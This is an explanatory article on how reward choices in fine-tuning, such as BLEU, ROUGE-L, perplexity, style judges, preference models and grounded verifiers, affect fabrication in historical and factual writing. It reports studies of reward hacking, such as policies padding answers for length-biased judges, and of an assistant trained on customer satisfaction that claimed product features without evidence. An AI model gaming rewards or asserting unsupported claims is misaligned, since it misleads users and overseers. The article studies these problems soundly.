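# Rewarding facts or fluency when fine-tuning language models on factual and historical text

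## How a reward changes what a language model writes

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of documents. In one common form, the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over the texts it may write. In factual and historical writing, a reward that reflects only the quality of the prose can favour accounts of things that never happened.

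Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook on this kind of training, shows how Tülu 3 405B, an openly released model, answered a question about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model wrote, "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," and then gave only the dates of his two terms. Another answer might be: "George W. Bush held the office in 2006, and began each morning by winding the brass ship's clock that his father had brought home from the Pacific." This answer names the right president but makes up the detail about the clock. It is arguably the better sentence, and few readers would think to doubt it.

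Which of the two answers training reinforces depends on the reward. A judge of style might well prefer the one with the clock. A check of every claim against a good biography would give the plain answer a higher score, and a check for only the right name would score the two equally.

### Imitation, preference and reinforcement

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers to questions by making each next token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers more probable. Before this stage, a model only continues text. The RLHF Book shows Llama 3.1 405B, without any fine-tuning, completing the sentence about 2006 with Bush's name and then continuing with text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Imitation teaches a model to answer and stop, but it includes no examples of what to avoid.

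In preference learning, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a language model modified to output a score, then learns to score the preferred answer higher. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and training shifts it toward those that earn more reward. The reward can come from a reward model, which is how preference data usually enters training, or from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. According to Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste with answers scored by a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgement with answers scored by a program.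 This division suits mathematics better than history, where programs can check few sentences.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a less computationally demanding variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

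Suppose the trainer samples four answers to the question about 2006. The first two are plain and correct, and the other two each contain an invented detail. A checker compares every claim with a reliable biography and gives 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean; every distance here is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Dividing by it gives +1, +1, −1, −1. These final numbers are the advantages. For answer i with reward rᵢ, group mean μ and group standard deviation σ:

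Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The optimizer then changes the model's weights to make the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the last two less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far on one batch of answers. The trainer then samples new answers. If the checker is replaced by a judge of style that prefers the invented details, the rewards become 0, 0, 1, 1 and every sign flips, while the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

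(The neat ±1 depends on a convention. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, average the squares over the whole group, as above. A program that divides by three instead of four gets about ±0.87. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, to avoid division by zero.)

In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the style judge's reward raises the probability of both the invented clock and the correct name. The name also appears in the losing answers, which lower its probability, so the changes to it roughly cancel. The net effect is mostly to make the clock more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, which assigns credit more precisely but needs a scorer that can judge the steps.

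The advantages are also purely relative. Four answers with scores of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 receive the same advantages as four answers with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A tiny difference in style can therefore cause a full-sized update. If all four answers contain a fabrication, the one with the highest score is still reinforced.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are simply right or wrong, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct answers out of G. This factor is 0.5 for two correct answers out of four, about 0.43 for one out of four, and zero for none or all. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group is all right or all wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. If the model gets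 an obscure date right one time in twenty, it therefore learns nothing from about 66% of groups of eight, compared with about 4% of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by σ gives some questions more weight than others for no good reason, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, without that division. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +1.73. The RLHF Book points out that the model may have the most to learn from questions it rarely gets right, and Dr. GRPO gives those questions less weight. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by answer length. That division spreads the penalty for a bad answer over its tokens, so a long bad answer is penalized less per token than a short one.

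### The penalty for drifting

Training on reward alone can carry a policy far from ordinary language. Recipes that use a learned reward model therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model, typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and E means the average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows when the policy often writes what the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement.

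The best policy under this objective has a known form, which *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses to compare training methods. Each answer gets a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β), the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the starting model gives the plain answer 80% of the time and the clock answer 20% of the time. The formula then gives the following chances of the clock answer after training.

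| β | Style judge: clock earns 1, plain earns 0 | Claim check: plain earns 1, clock earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 0.5% |

The penalty slows movement in both columns. It depends only on what the starting model tended to write, whether or not that was true. If that model had given the clock answer 80% of the time, a claim check at β = 1 would lower that figure only to 60%.

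The argument for the penalty is that the reward is imperfect. If training maximises the learned score alone, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a statistical reason to stay near the starting model, where the policy's answers resemble the texts the reward model was trained on. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also lists language drift and the forgetting of earlier abilities among the problems the penalty is meant to limit. However, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a fixed starting model restricts the direction in which the policy can improve.

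Many recipes for mathematics and code now set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Mittal and colleagues note that the policy may then collapse onto a single top-scoring answer. They also note that interest in the penalty has been strongest for tasks without a definite check, where a policy can game the reward. Writing historical prose is mostly a task of this kind.

Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimises. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that the usual version of GRPO does not follow the exact gradient of the objective above, so the same value of β can have different effects in two training programs.

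### Faithfulness, factuality and fabrication

Whether an answer is right depends on what it is compared with. An answer is faithful if it agrees with a document supplied to the model, and factual if it agrees with the world, as judged from reliable evidence.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary detail that is factual but not faithful to its source. A BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. The human-written summary correctly gives the year as 2016. Conversely, a summary that repeats a chronicle's wrong date for a battle is faithful but not factual.

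Maynez and colleagues also sort unfaithful details by origin. Intrinsic errors recombine words from the article into something it does not support, as when one system's summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Extrinsic errors add details that are not in the article, such as the first name when another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

A fabrication is a specific claim that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence. Much of the literature instead uses the word hallucination, whose meaning has changed. Maynez and colleagues used it for any span of a summary that the document did not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how later work extended it to fluent text that is wrong about the world. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also includes statements that look factual but that no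 known evidence can verify. That last category matters for history, because the claim that Bush wound such a clock is a fabrication even if nobody can disprove it.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as evidence, so whoever designs the reward must decide. "2016" is a fabrication if the article is the only evidence, but not if election records also count. Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting background knowledge when it is correct, but acknowledge that researchers disagree on this.

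### Surface-scored, grounded and composite rewards

A surface-scored reward scores wording, fluency, style or apparent quality without checking claims against evidence. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) reward a translation or summary for its average similarity to the policy's other attempts at the same input. They wanted to save computation, not to check facts. The score would fail as a fact check because several attempts with the same wrong date could still score highly for similarity.

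A grounded reward depends on whether a source, retrieved evidence or a reference record supports the text's claims. The program or model that checks this support is called the verifier. The distinction between grounded and surface rewards is separate from the one between learned judges and programs. For example, a program can give a surface score by counting long words, and a trained model can give a grounded score by comparing an answer with a biography.

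The reward also depends on how much of the text the verifier examines. Shah and colleagues describe the standard check for mathematics, which extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the known solution. Applied to the question about 2006, such a check finds "George W. Bush" in both answers and gives both 1. That reward is grounded, but it doesn't penalize the claim about the clock. A verifier that splits each answer into claims would find support for all three claims in the plain answer (the name and two dates) but only one of the two in the other, so it would score them 1 and 0.5.

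A composite reward combines several scores, usually to encourage both good prose and true claims. Suppose a style judge gives the plain answer 0.5 and the clock answer 0.9. Added to their claim scores of 1.0 and 0.5, these give totals of 1.5 and 1.4, so the plain answer wins. If style counts double, the clock answer wins, 2.3 to 2.0. A composite counts as grounded only if at least one of its parts checks claims against evidence, so a sum of fluency, length and vocabulary scores is still a surface score.

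## What surface-scored rewards measure

A surface-scored reward depends only on its inputs. Overlap metrics compare an answer with a reference text, usually a good answer that a person or another model wrote in advance. Likelihood scores use the probabilities a language model assigns to the answer's words. Style scores compare the answer with a sample of an author's prose, and preference models use only the prompt and the answer. None of these methods looks up claims, so they can all miss false ones, in different ways.

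### Word overlap with a reference

BLEU began as a metric for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With the usual equal weights:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference.

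ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words, precision (P) is L divided by the answer's length in words, and recall (R) is L divided by the reference's length. The score combines the two, usually as 2PR/(P + R).

Take the reference "The Great Fire of London began on 2 September 1666 in Pudding Lane", which has 13 words. An answer that changes 1666 to 1665 keeps 12 of them in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 12/13, about 0.92. The true sentence "A Pudding Lane bakery caught fire in September 1666, burning much of London" also has 13 words. At most three of them match in order (fire, September, 1666), so it scores 3/13, about 0.23. BLEU ranks the two sentences the same way. It gives the false one 0.76 and the true one zero, because the true one shares no run of three words with the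 reference. (Many programs smooth the formula, which turns the zero into a small positive number.)

Replacing "began" with "started" gives the same scores as getting the year wrong, 0.92 on ROUGE-L and 0.76 on BLEU. Both metrics reflect that one word in 13 differs, but not whether the difference matters. BLEU also depends on the word's position. "Pudding Street" is as wrong as 1665, but it scores 0.91 on BLEU because the error is in the last word, where it breaks fewer n-grams.

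BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarities between embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for words in their context. It pairs each reference word with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities to get recall:

R = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the vector for the i-th of n reference words, and vⱼ is the vector for the j-th answer word. Precision is computed in the other direction, from answer to reference. Comparing vectors gives "started" credit for resembling "began", but it also gives 1665 credit for resembling 1666, since both are years in the same position. The wrong date may therefore lower the score very little.

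A reference also covers only what its writer chose to include. Suppose two answers copy the reference and each adds nine words. One adds "where a baker's cat had knocked over a candle", which is invented. The other adds "and destroyed some thirteen thousand houses in four days", which is roughly right. Both answers get a ROUGE-L score of 0.74.

### Fluency as likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood, NLL, is the average of −log p over those tokens, and it is low when the text is easy to predict. A designer can turn it into a fluency reward between 0 and 1:

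r = exp(−β · NLL)

Here β sets how steeply the reward falls and is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Researchers often report exp(NLL), called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When β is 1, the fluency reward is one divided by the perplexity.

Invented history can be very easy to predict. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China's dynastic histories. In one prompt, the admiral Zheng He had returned from the far west with the art of flight. In the model's continuation, the emperor has the device tested in the palace gardens, rewards Zheng He with silver, and orders the Ministry of Works to build ten flying boats for sea patrols.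 The passage has the grammar and administrative detail of a chronicle.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model's probabilities differed between real and invented history. They wrote 92 prompts about real events and 92 about invented ones. Mean perplexity was 31.3 for the real events and 74.7 for the invented ones, a ratio of 2.39. A third group, which added a fictional action to a real event, averaged 132.8. No prompt about a real event appeared word for word more than once in the training data, so the gap probably comes from learned associations among people, places and events rather than from memorised sentences.

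The ratio compares averages, and the two groups overlap a good deal. The standard deviations were 26.3 for the real prompts and 52.5 for the invented ones. If both groups followed bell curves, a random invented prompt would have a higher perplexity than a random real one about 77% of the time. The pattern also depends on the model. The ratio ranged from 1.70 to 2.51 across four English GPT-2 models, but it was 0.55 and 0.78 for two small Japanese models. The real events had the higher average in both Japanese models, though neither difference was statistically significant.

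No fixed perplexity separates true text from false, either. A separate set of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts averaged 229, far above the invented history, because the historical prompts all used stock phrases about reigns and famous men. At β = 0.1, the fluency reward would be about 0.71 for the real event (perplexity 31.3), 0.65 for the invented event (74.7) and 0.58 for an ordinary sentence (229). The invented event would thus score slightly closer to the real one than to the ordinary sentence.

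Chen and colleagues go further and call the 2.39 ratio the only detectable difference between the model's invented chronicles and genuine history. Their measurements don't support that, because they measured the ratio on prompts they had written themselves. A model's own inventions draw on text to which it already assigns a high probability, so the gap for them may be much smaller. That gap would matter more in fine-tuning, because the reward scores the model's own writing.

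Modest wording was no better a guide. The model used uncertain phrases in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. In the old texts, a minister often declares his ignorance as a courtesy before giving a confident answer, and the model copied this convention. The researchers treat this result as suggestive, since it rests on seven snapshots of one training run. A reward for humble phrasing could therefore reinforce a literary convention instead of honest admissions of ignorance.

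### Style

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. For Twain, they cut *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* into 1,500-word passages and gave the model a plot and a sample passage. A judge compared the styles of two texts by turning each into a vector and scoring the vectors' similarity from 0 to 1.

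Existing embedding models poorly distinguished passages by the same author from passages by different authors. The one the team eventually chose gave same-author pairs an average similarity of 0.720 and different-author pairs 0.664. After further training on 100,000 labelled pairs, the averages were 0.679 and 0.273.

The labels came partly from authorship. Two original passages from different books by one author got a 1, and two by different authors got a 0. For the values between, the team had a language model rewrite a share of the sentences in each passage. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares rewritten, the target similarity is

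((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))²

rounded to the nearest tenth. Two passages with 30% of their sentences rewritten get 0.7. Whether the new sentences were true plays no part in the label. Liu and colleagues also paired only books on the same subject, so that the judge would learn voice and not topic. The better such a judge works, the less its score should change when the facts do.

The composite reward gave the most weight to style and less to content quality and completeness. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An account of the Great Fire in Twain's voice might score 0.9 for style, 0.7 for content and 1 for completeness, for a total of 0.85. A flat account that scored 0.3 for style and the same on the rest would total 0.49. If the content score reflects only how well the story is told, dating the fire to 1665 instead of 1666 would change neither total.

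None of this is a fault in a system for writing fiction, where invention is the task, but it would be a problem if someone used the same reward for a biography. The trained model averaged 0.893 for style across the four authors, higher than the open-weight models in the comparison, although this score came from the same judge that supplied the reward.

### Learned preference models and judges

Preference models, the reward models trained on compared pairs of answers, usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It turns the scores of two answers into a probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂:

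P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the answer leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

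Suppose annotators compare the two answers about George W. Bush and prefer the one with the brass ship's clock 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores give the clock answer a lead of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the annotators had looked up the clock and rejected it, the plain answer would score higher. The formula has no term for the annotators' reasons, so a preference model's scores depend on how well they checked the answers.

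Some trainers instead ask a general-purpose language model to rate an answer or choose between two. The model's instructions may mention accuracy, but without supplied evidence it can rely only on what it learned in training.

A preference model usually starts as a language model, and people often prefer correct answers, so it may still penalise some factual errors from memory. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 475 factual prompts from real users. For each prompt, the reward model scores four answers, only one of them accurate, and passes if the accurate one scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the wrong answers arose naturally, and others came from models instructed to make subtle errors.

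The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, all from 2025 or earlier, passed between 67.4% and 87.2% of the time. The best model ranked a false answer first in about one prompt in eight, and the weakest did so in about one in three. The labels are also imperfect. Two language models judged each answer separately, and the team kept only the answers on which both agreed, with spot checks. A mistake that both models missed would count as accurate, which seems most likely for obscure facts, including many historical ones.

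The older *RM-Bench* (2024) had more reliable labels but fewer examples. Its builders took GPT-4o answers, added factual errors to copies, and had people confirm that the originals were correct and the copies wrong. This left 183 pairs. JudgeBench has 620 pairs and prioritizes factual and logical correctness over human preference. Researchers still used these tests in 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports factuality on RewardBench 2 as a separate score, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses both RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench.

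A reward model's benchmark score only partly predicts how well it will work in training. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the average benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks, and the factuality score was the best single predictor. They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO. Poor reward models could be identified from their benchmark scores, but those with overall scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers helped little because the team had built them from a different starting model than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tülu 3 policy, although both descend from the same base model.

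### Comparing the scores as training rewards

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, ran the same GRPO training with each of four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a preference model called GRM-llama-3B, and their own PrefBERT. The prompts were general instructions, writing tasks based on web documents, and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

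PrefBERT is a small model with 150 million parameters that takes a reference and an answer together and predicts a quality rating. It was trained on ratings s from 1 to 5, rescaled to (s − 1)/4. Some of those ratings concerned correctness, so PrefBERT may have learned to detect some conflicts with the reference as well as bad writing.

GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and four members of the team did the same for a sample of 150 prompts without seeing which model had written what. For the policy with 3 billion parameters, the results were:

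| Training reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 ranked the GRM-llama-3B policy first and the human raters ranked it last, apparently because of its very long answers. The two overlap rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, barely changed the human ratings. With a smaller policy of 1.5 billion parameters, ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's rating from 3.21 to 2.62 and BERTScore lowered it to 2.47.

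PrefBERT did best overall, but its human rating calls for some caution. The average of 3.36 is lower than the averages for all three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. More importantly for fabrication, each rating combined factuality with other qualities, and Li and colleagues did not count false claims. A policy could therefore rank higher in this table by writing more clearly while inventing just as much.

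### When the reference is true

Overlap with an accurate reference does carry some information about facts. An exact copy of the sentence about the Great Fire gets a BLEU score of 1 and the copy with the wrong year gets 0.76, so BLEU ranks the true answer higher when two answers differ only in the date. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which the prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18 and the answer with 6.955 billion scored 0.10, although part of that lead came from matching the reference's language labels.

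On a sample of about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references agreed with people's preferences 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better (the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6%), and always choosing the longer answer scored 65.1%. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference, falling to 60.9% with a single reference from a very weak language model, which was worse than always choosing the longer answer.

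Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 prompts in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the references, GRPO with a reward model, and GRPO with BLEU. The prompts came from a pool in which people had written a little under half of the references and language models the rest.

To measure factuality, the team used VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the results support. F1@K combines precision with a recall term, so that a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. The recall term reaches its maximum once an answer contains K supported claims. K is the median number of claims for the dataset, which is 21 for AskHistorians, a set of questions from a history forum. Each cell below gives precision, then F1@K, in per cent.

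| Questions | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians (100) | 48.4 / 51.4 | 45.0 / 50.5 | 49.4 / 54.2 |
| LongFact (100) | 82.6 / 81.6 | 81.6 / 87.0 | 84.9 / 89.0 |
| FreshQA (200) | 57.2 / 45.0 | 56.0 / 60.7 | 63.9 / 60.5 |

The policy trained on BLEU had the highest precision on all three sets. This is good evidence that a crude overlap score with decent references can do better on facts than a learned reward model that sees no reference. The evidence for BLEU itself is weaker, because on the history questions, plain imitation of the same references came within one point of the BLEU policy's precision, a negligible gap for 100 questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the references.

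The history figures are also low for every method. About half of the claims or more lacked support, although some of these may be true, because VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the search is inconclusive. For example, when asked a FreshQA question about the world's oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, but each gave her a different birthday in 1903 (5 March, 21 March and 2 July), and VeriScore rejected all three dates.

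Chang and colleagues report no factuality scores for the model before training, so their results show how the three methods rank against each other but not whether training on BLEU made the model invent less than it did before.

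## Why optimising a surface score can increase fabrication

A surface score gives true and false details the same credit, so training on it may not reduce fabrication. Experiments suggest four reasons it can also increase fabrication. Raters and judges prefer detailed answers, so the model makes more claims. They also prefer confident answers, so it stops hedging. Training on facts the model doesn't already know teaches it to answer without knowing. Finally, repeated selection amplifies the errors the scorer misses.

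### The payoff from a doubtful detail

Suppose a policy is writing a short biography and could add one more detail, which is true with probability *p*. If each added detail raises the surface score by *a*, the policy gains *a* by adding it, however small *p* is.

A grounded reward could instead give +1 for a true detail, −λ for a false one and 0 for leaving the detail out. The expected gain from including it is then

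p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2, the threshold is two thirds. A detail with p = 0.4 gains a under the surface score and loses 0.8 on average under the grounded reward. A whole biography might offer the following choices.

| Detail | Chance that it is true | Surface gain | Grounded gain (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.95 | a | +0.85 |
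| Occupation | 0.9 | a | +0.7 |
| Birth year | 0.8 | a | +0.4 |
| Birthplace | 0.6 | a | −0.2 |
| School | 0.4 | a | −0.8 |
| Wedding date | 0.2 | a | −1.4 |

The grounded reward is highest when the model stops after the birth year, which gives an expected 2.65 true details and 0.35 false ones. The surface score is highest when it writes all six details, which gives an expected 3.85 true and 2.15 false. The longer biography contains more true details, but 60% of the details it adds are expected to be false.

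Reinforcing high-scoring answers has, on average, a similar effect to choosing answers by these sums, although the policy never calculates them. The grounded reward can make a policy selective only if the model has some internal signal that differs between facts it has learned well and facts it has not. Without that signal, training can only teach it to give wedding dates for everyone or for no one.

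### Raters and judges prefer detail

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *FLAME*, that ordinary preference training can add false claims. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then had the model rate its own answers to new prompts for how well they followed the instruction. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on pairs of high-rated and low-rated answers. The rater looked nothing up, so apart from the choice of algorithm, this was the same as training on a surface-scored reward. An automated judge preferred the new model's answers to the old model's 72.9% of the time.

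The team then asked for biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, a program that splits a text into short claims and checks each against Wikipedia. They also built a second set of preference pairs, using a reward that measured the share of an answer's claims supported by retrieved evidence. The full FLAME recipe used both sets of pairs and, in the first stage, replaced the human answers to factual prompts with answers from the original model.

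| Training | Precision | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Then DPO on instruction following | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Then DPO on factuality | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Then DPO on both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Full FLAME recipe | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

After DPO on instruction following, the average biography was 22% longer, with 3.5 more supported claims and 8.2 more unsupported ones. About 30% of the net increase in claims was supported, compared with 44% of the claims in biographies before DPO. This resembles the example above, where each further detail is less likely to be true.

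The effect was milder on the other two test sets. On 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, answers gained an average of 6.2 supported claims and 5.6 unsupported ones, and precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. On 141 prompts from FAVA, they gained 6.9 and 1.0, but precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. (Precision is the average of each answer's share of supported claims, so it can fall even when the supported share of all claims taken together rises.) The number of unsupported claims per answer rose on all three sets, but their share of all claims did not rise on all three. With λ = 2, the change would lower the score by 12.9 points per biography and raise it by 4.9 points per FAVA answer.

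Lin and colleagues blame the rater's preference for long, detailed answers, and later work finds the same preference in many reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the reward models and language-model judges it tested chose verbose answers 60.1% of the time and answers with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time. Across all the biases tested, the automated preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies learn to give longer answers because these reliably raise the reward, even when accuracy and faithfulness do not improve. The very long answers from the policy trained on GRM-llama-3B are one example.

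Length itself is harmless if the extra sentences are explanations or true facts. A more direct test is to reward writing quality alone and count the fabrications. When *HARPO* (2026) did this in one run, the judged fabrication rate rose from 7.34% to 24.31%.

Correcting for length can also make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that balancing the training data by length weakened the link between length and reward, but the corrected models agreed less often with people's preferences overall. Their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Historical questions often need long answers, so a flat penalty on length would remove good material along with invented material.

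### Raters and judges prefer confidence

An answer can also become less reliable without growing longer, if it replaces an admission that information is missing with a definite claim. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this in a simulated shop. The customer could see only prices, while the assistant helping them had a table of product features. For each product, the table showed that it had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the entry blank. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

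| Entry in the product table | Assistant claims the feature, before → after | Assistant admits not knowing, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Blank | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

In the blank condition, a claim that the product has the feature is a fabrication because the assistant has no evidence for it. Such claims became four times as common after training. The team also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the features and recorded the probability assigned to each answer. These probabilities matched the table better than the trained assistant's statements to customers. Training had changed what the model asserted much more than what it could identify as true.

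The result is less general than it appears. Definite denials in the blank condition also fell, from 16.8% to 5.8%, so the reward encouraged good news more than confidence in general. The product was always the cheapest of three, which made a positive answer especially welcome. A reward for historical writing would create similar pressure where readers hope for a particular answer, such as confirmation that a family legend is true.

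Evidence from other settings supports both parts of this explanation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because they sounded assertive, agreed with the reader or were long. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer, and that preference models sometimes score it above the truth. It also reports an experiment in which training five models to imitate warmer conversations, without any reward, increased agreement with users' false beliefs by about 40%. Some of the effect can therefore come from the tone of the training text.

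### Training on facts the model does not know

A fine-tuning example may contain a fact that was rare or absent in the model's original training. The model can then lower its training loss by learning what answers to hard questions usually look like, without learning the fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on Llama-2 7B.

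They first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the model. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then changed only the training labels for the unfamiliar questions. In one version, every question was labelled with its correct answer, and the fine-tuned model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. In another, the unfamiliar questions were labelled "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply instead. A control version assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the number of "I don't know" labels could not explain the result.

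A multiple-choice version shows the mechanism more clearly. The researchers made B the answer to half of the unfamiliar training questions and C the answer to the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions then approached an even split between B and C, whichever answer was correct, because it had learned a default for questions it could not answer.

The same thing happened in a reinforcement learning experiment. Both rewards gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is 5p − 3. If abstaining gives −3, any answer with some chance of being correct is better, and the model trained with this reward learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. If abstaining gives 0, answering is better only when p is above 0.6, which is λ/(1 + λ) for λ = 1.5.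 The model trained with this reward learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. The experiment also confirms that the model had some usable signal of whether its answers were likely to be correct, as the payoff argument requires.

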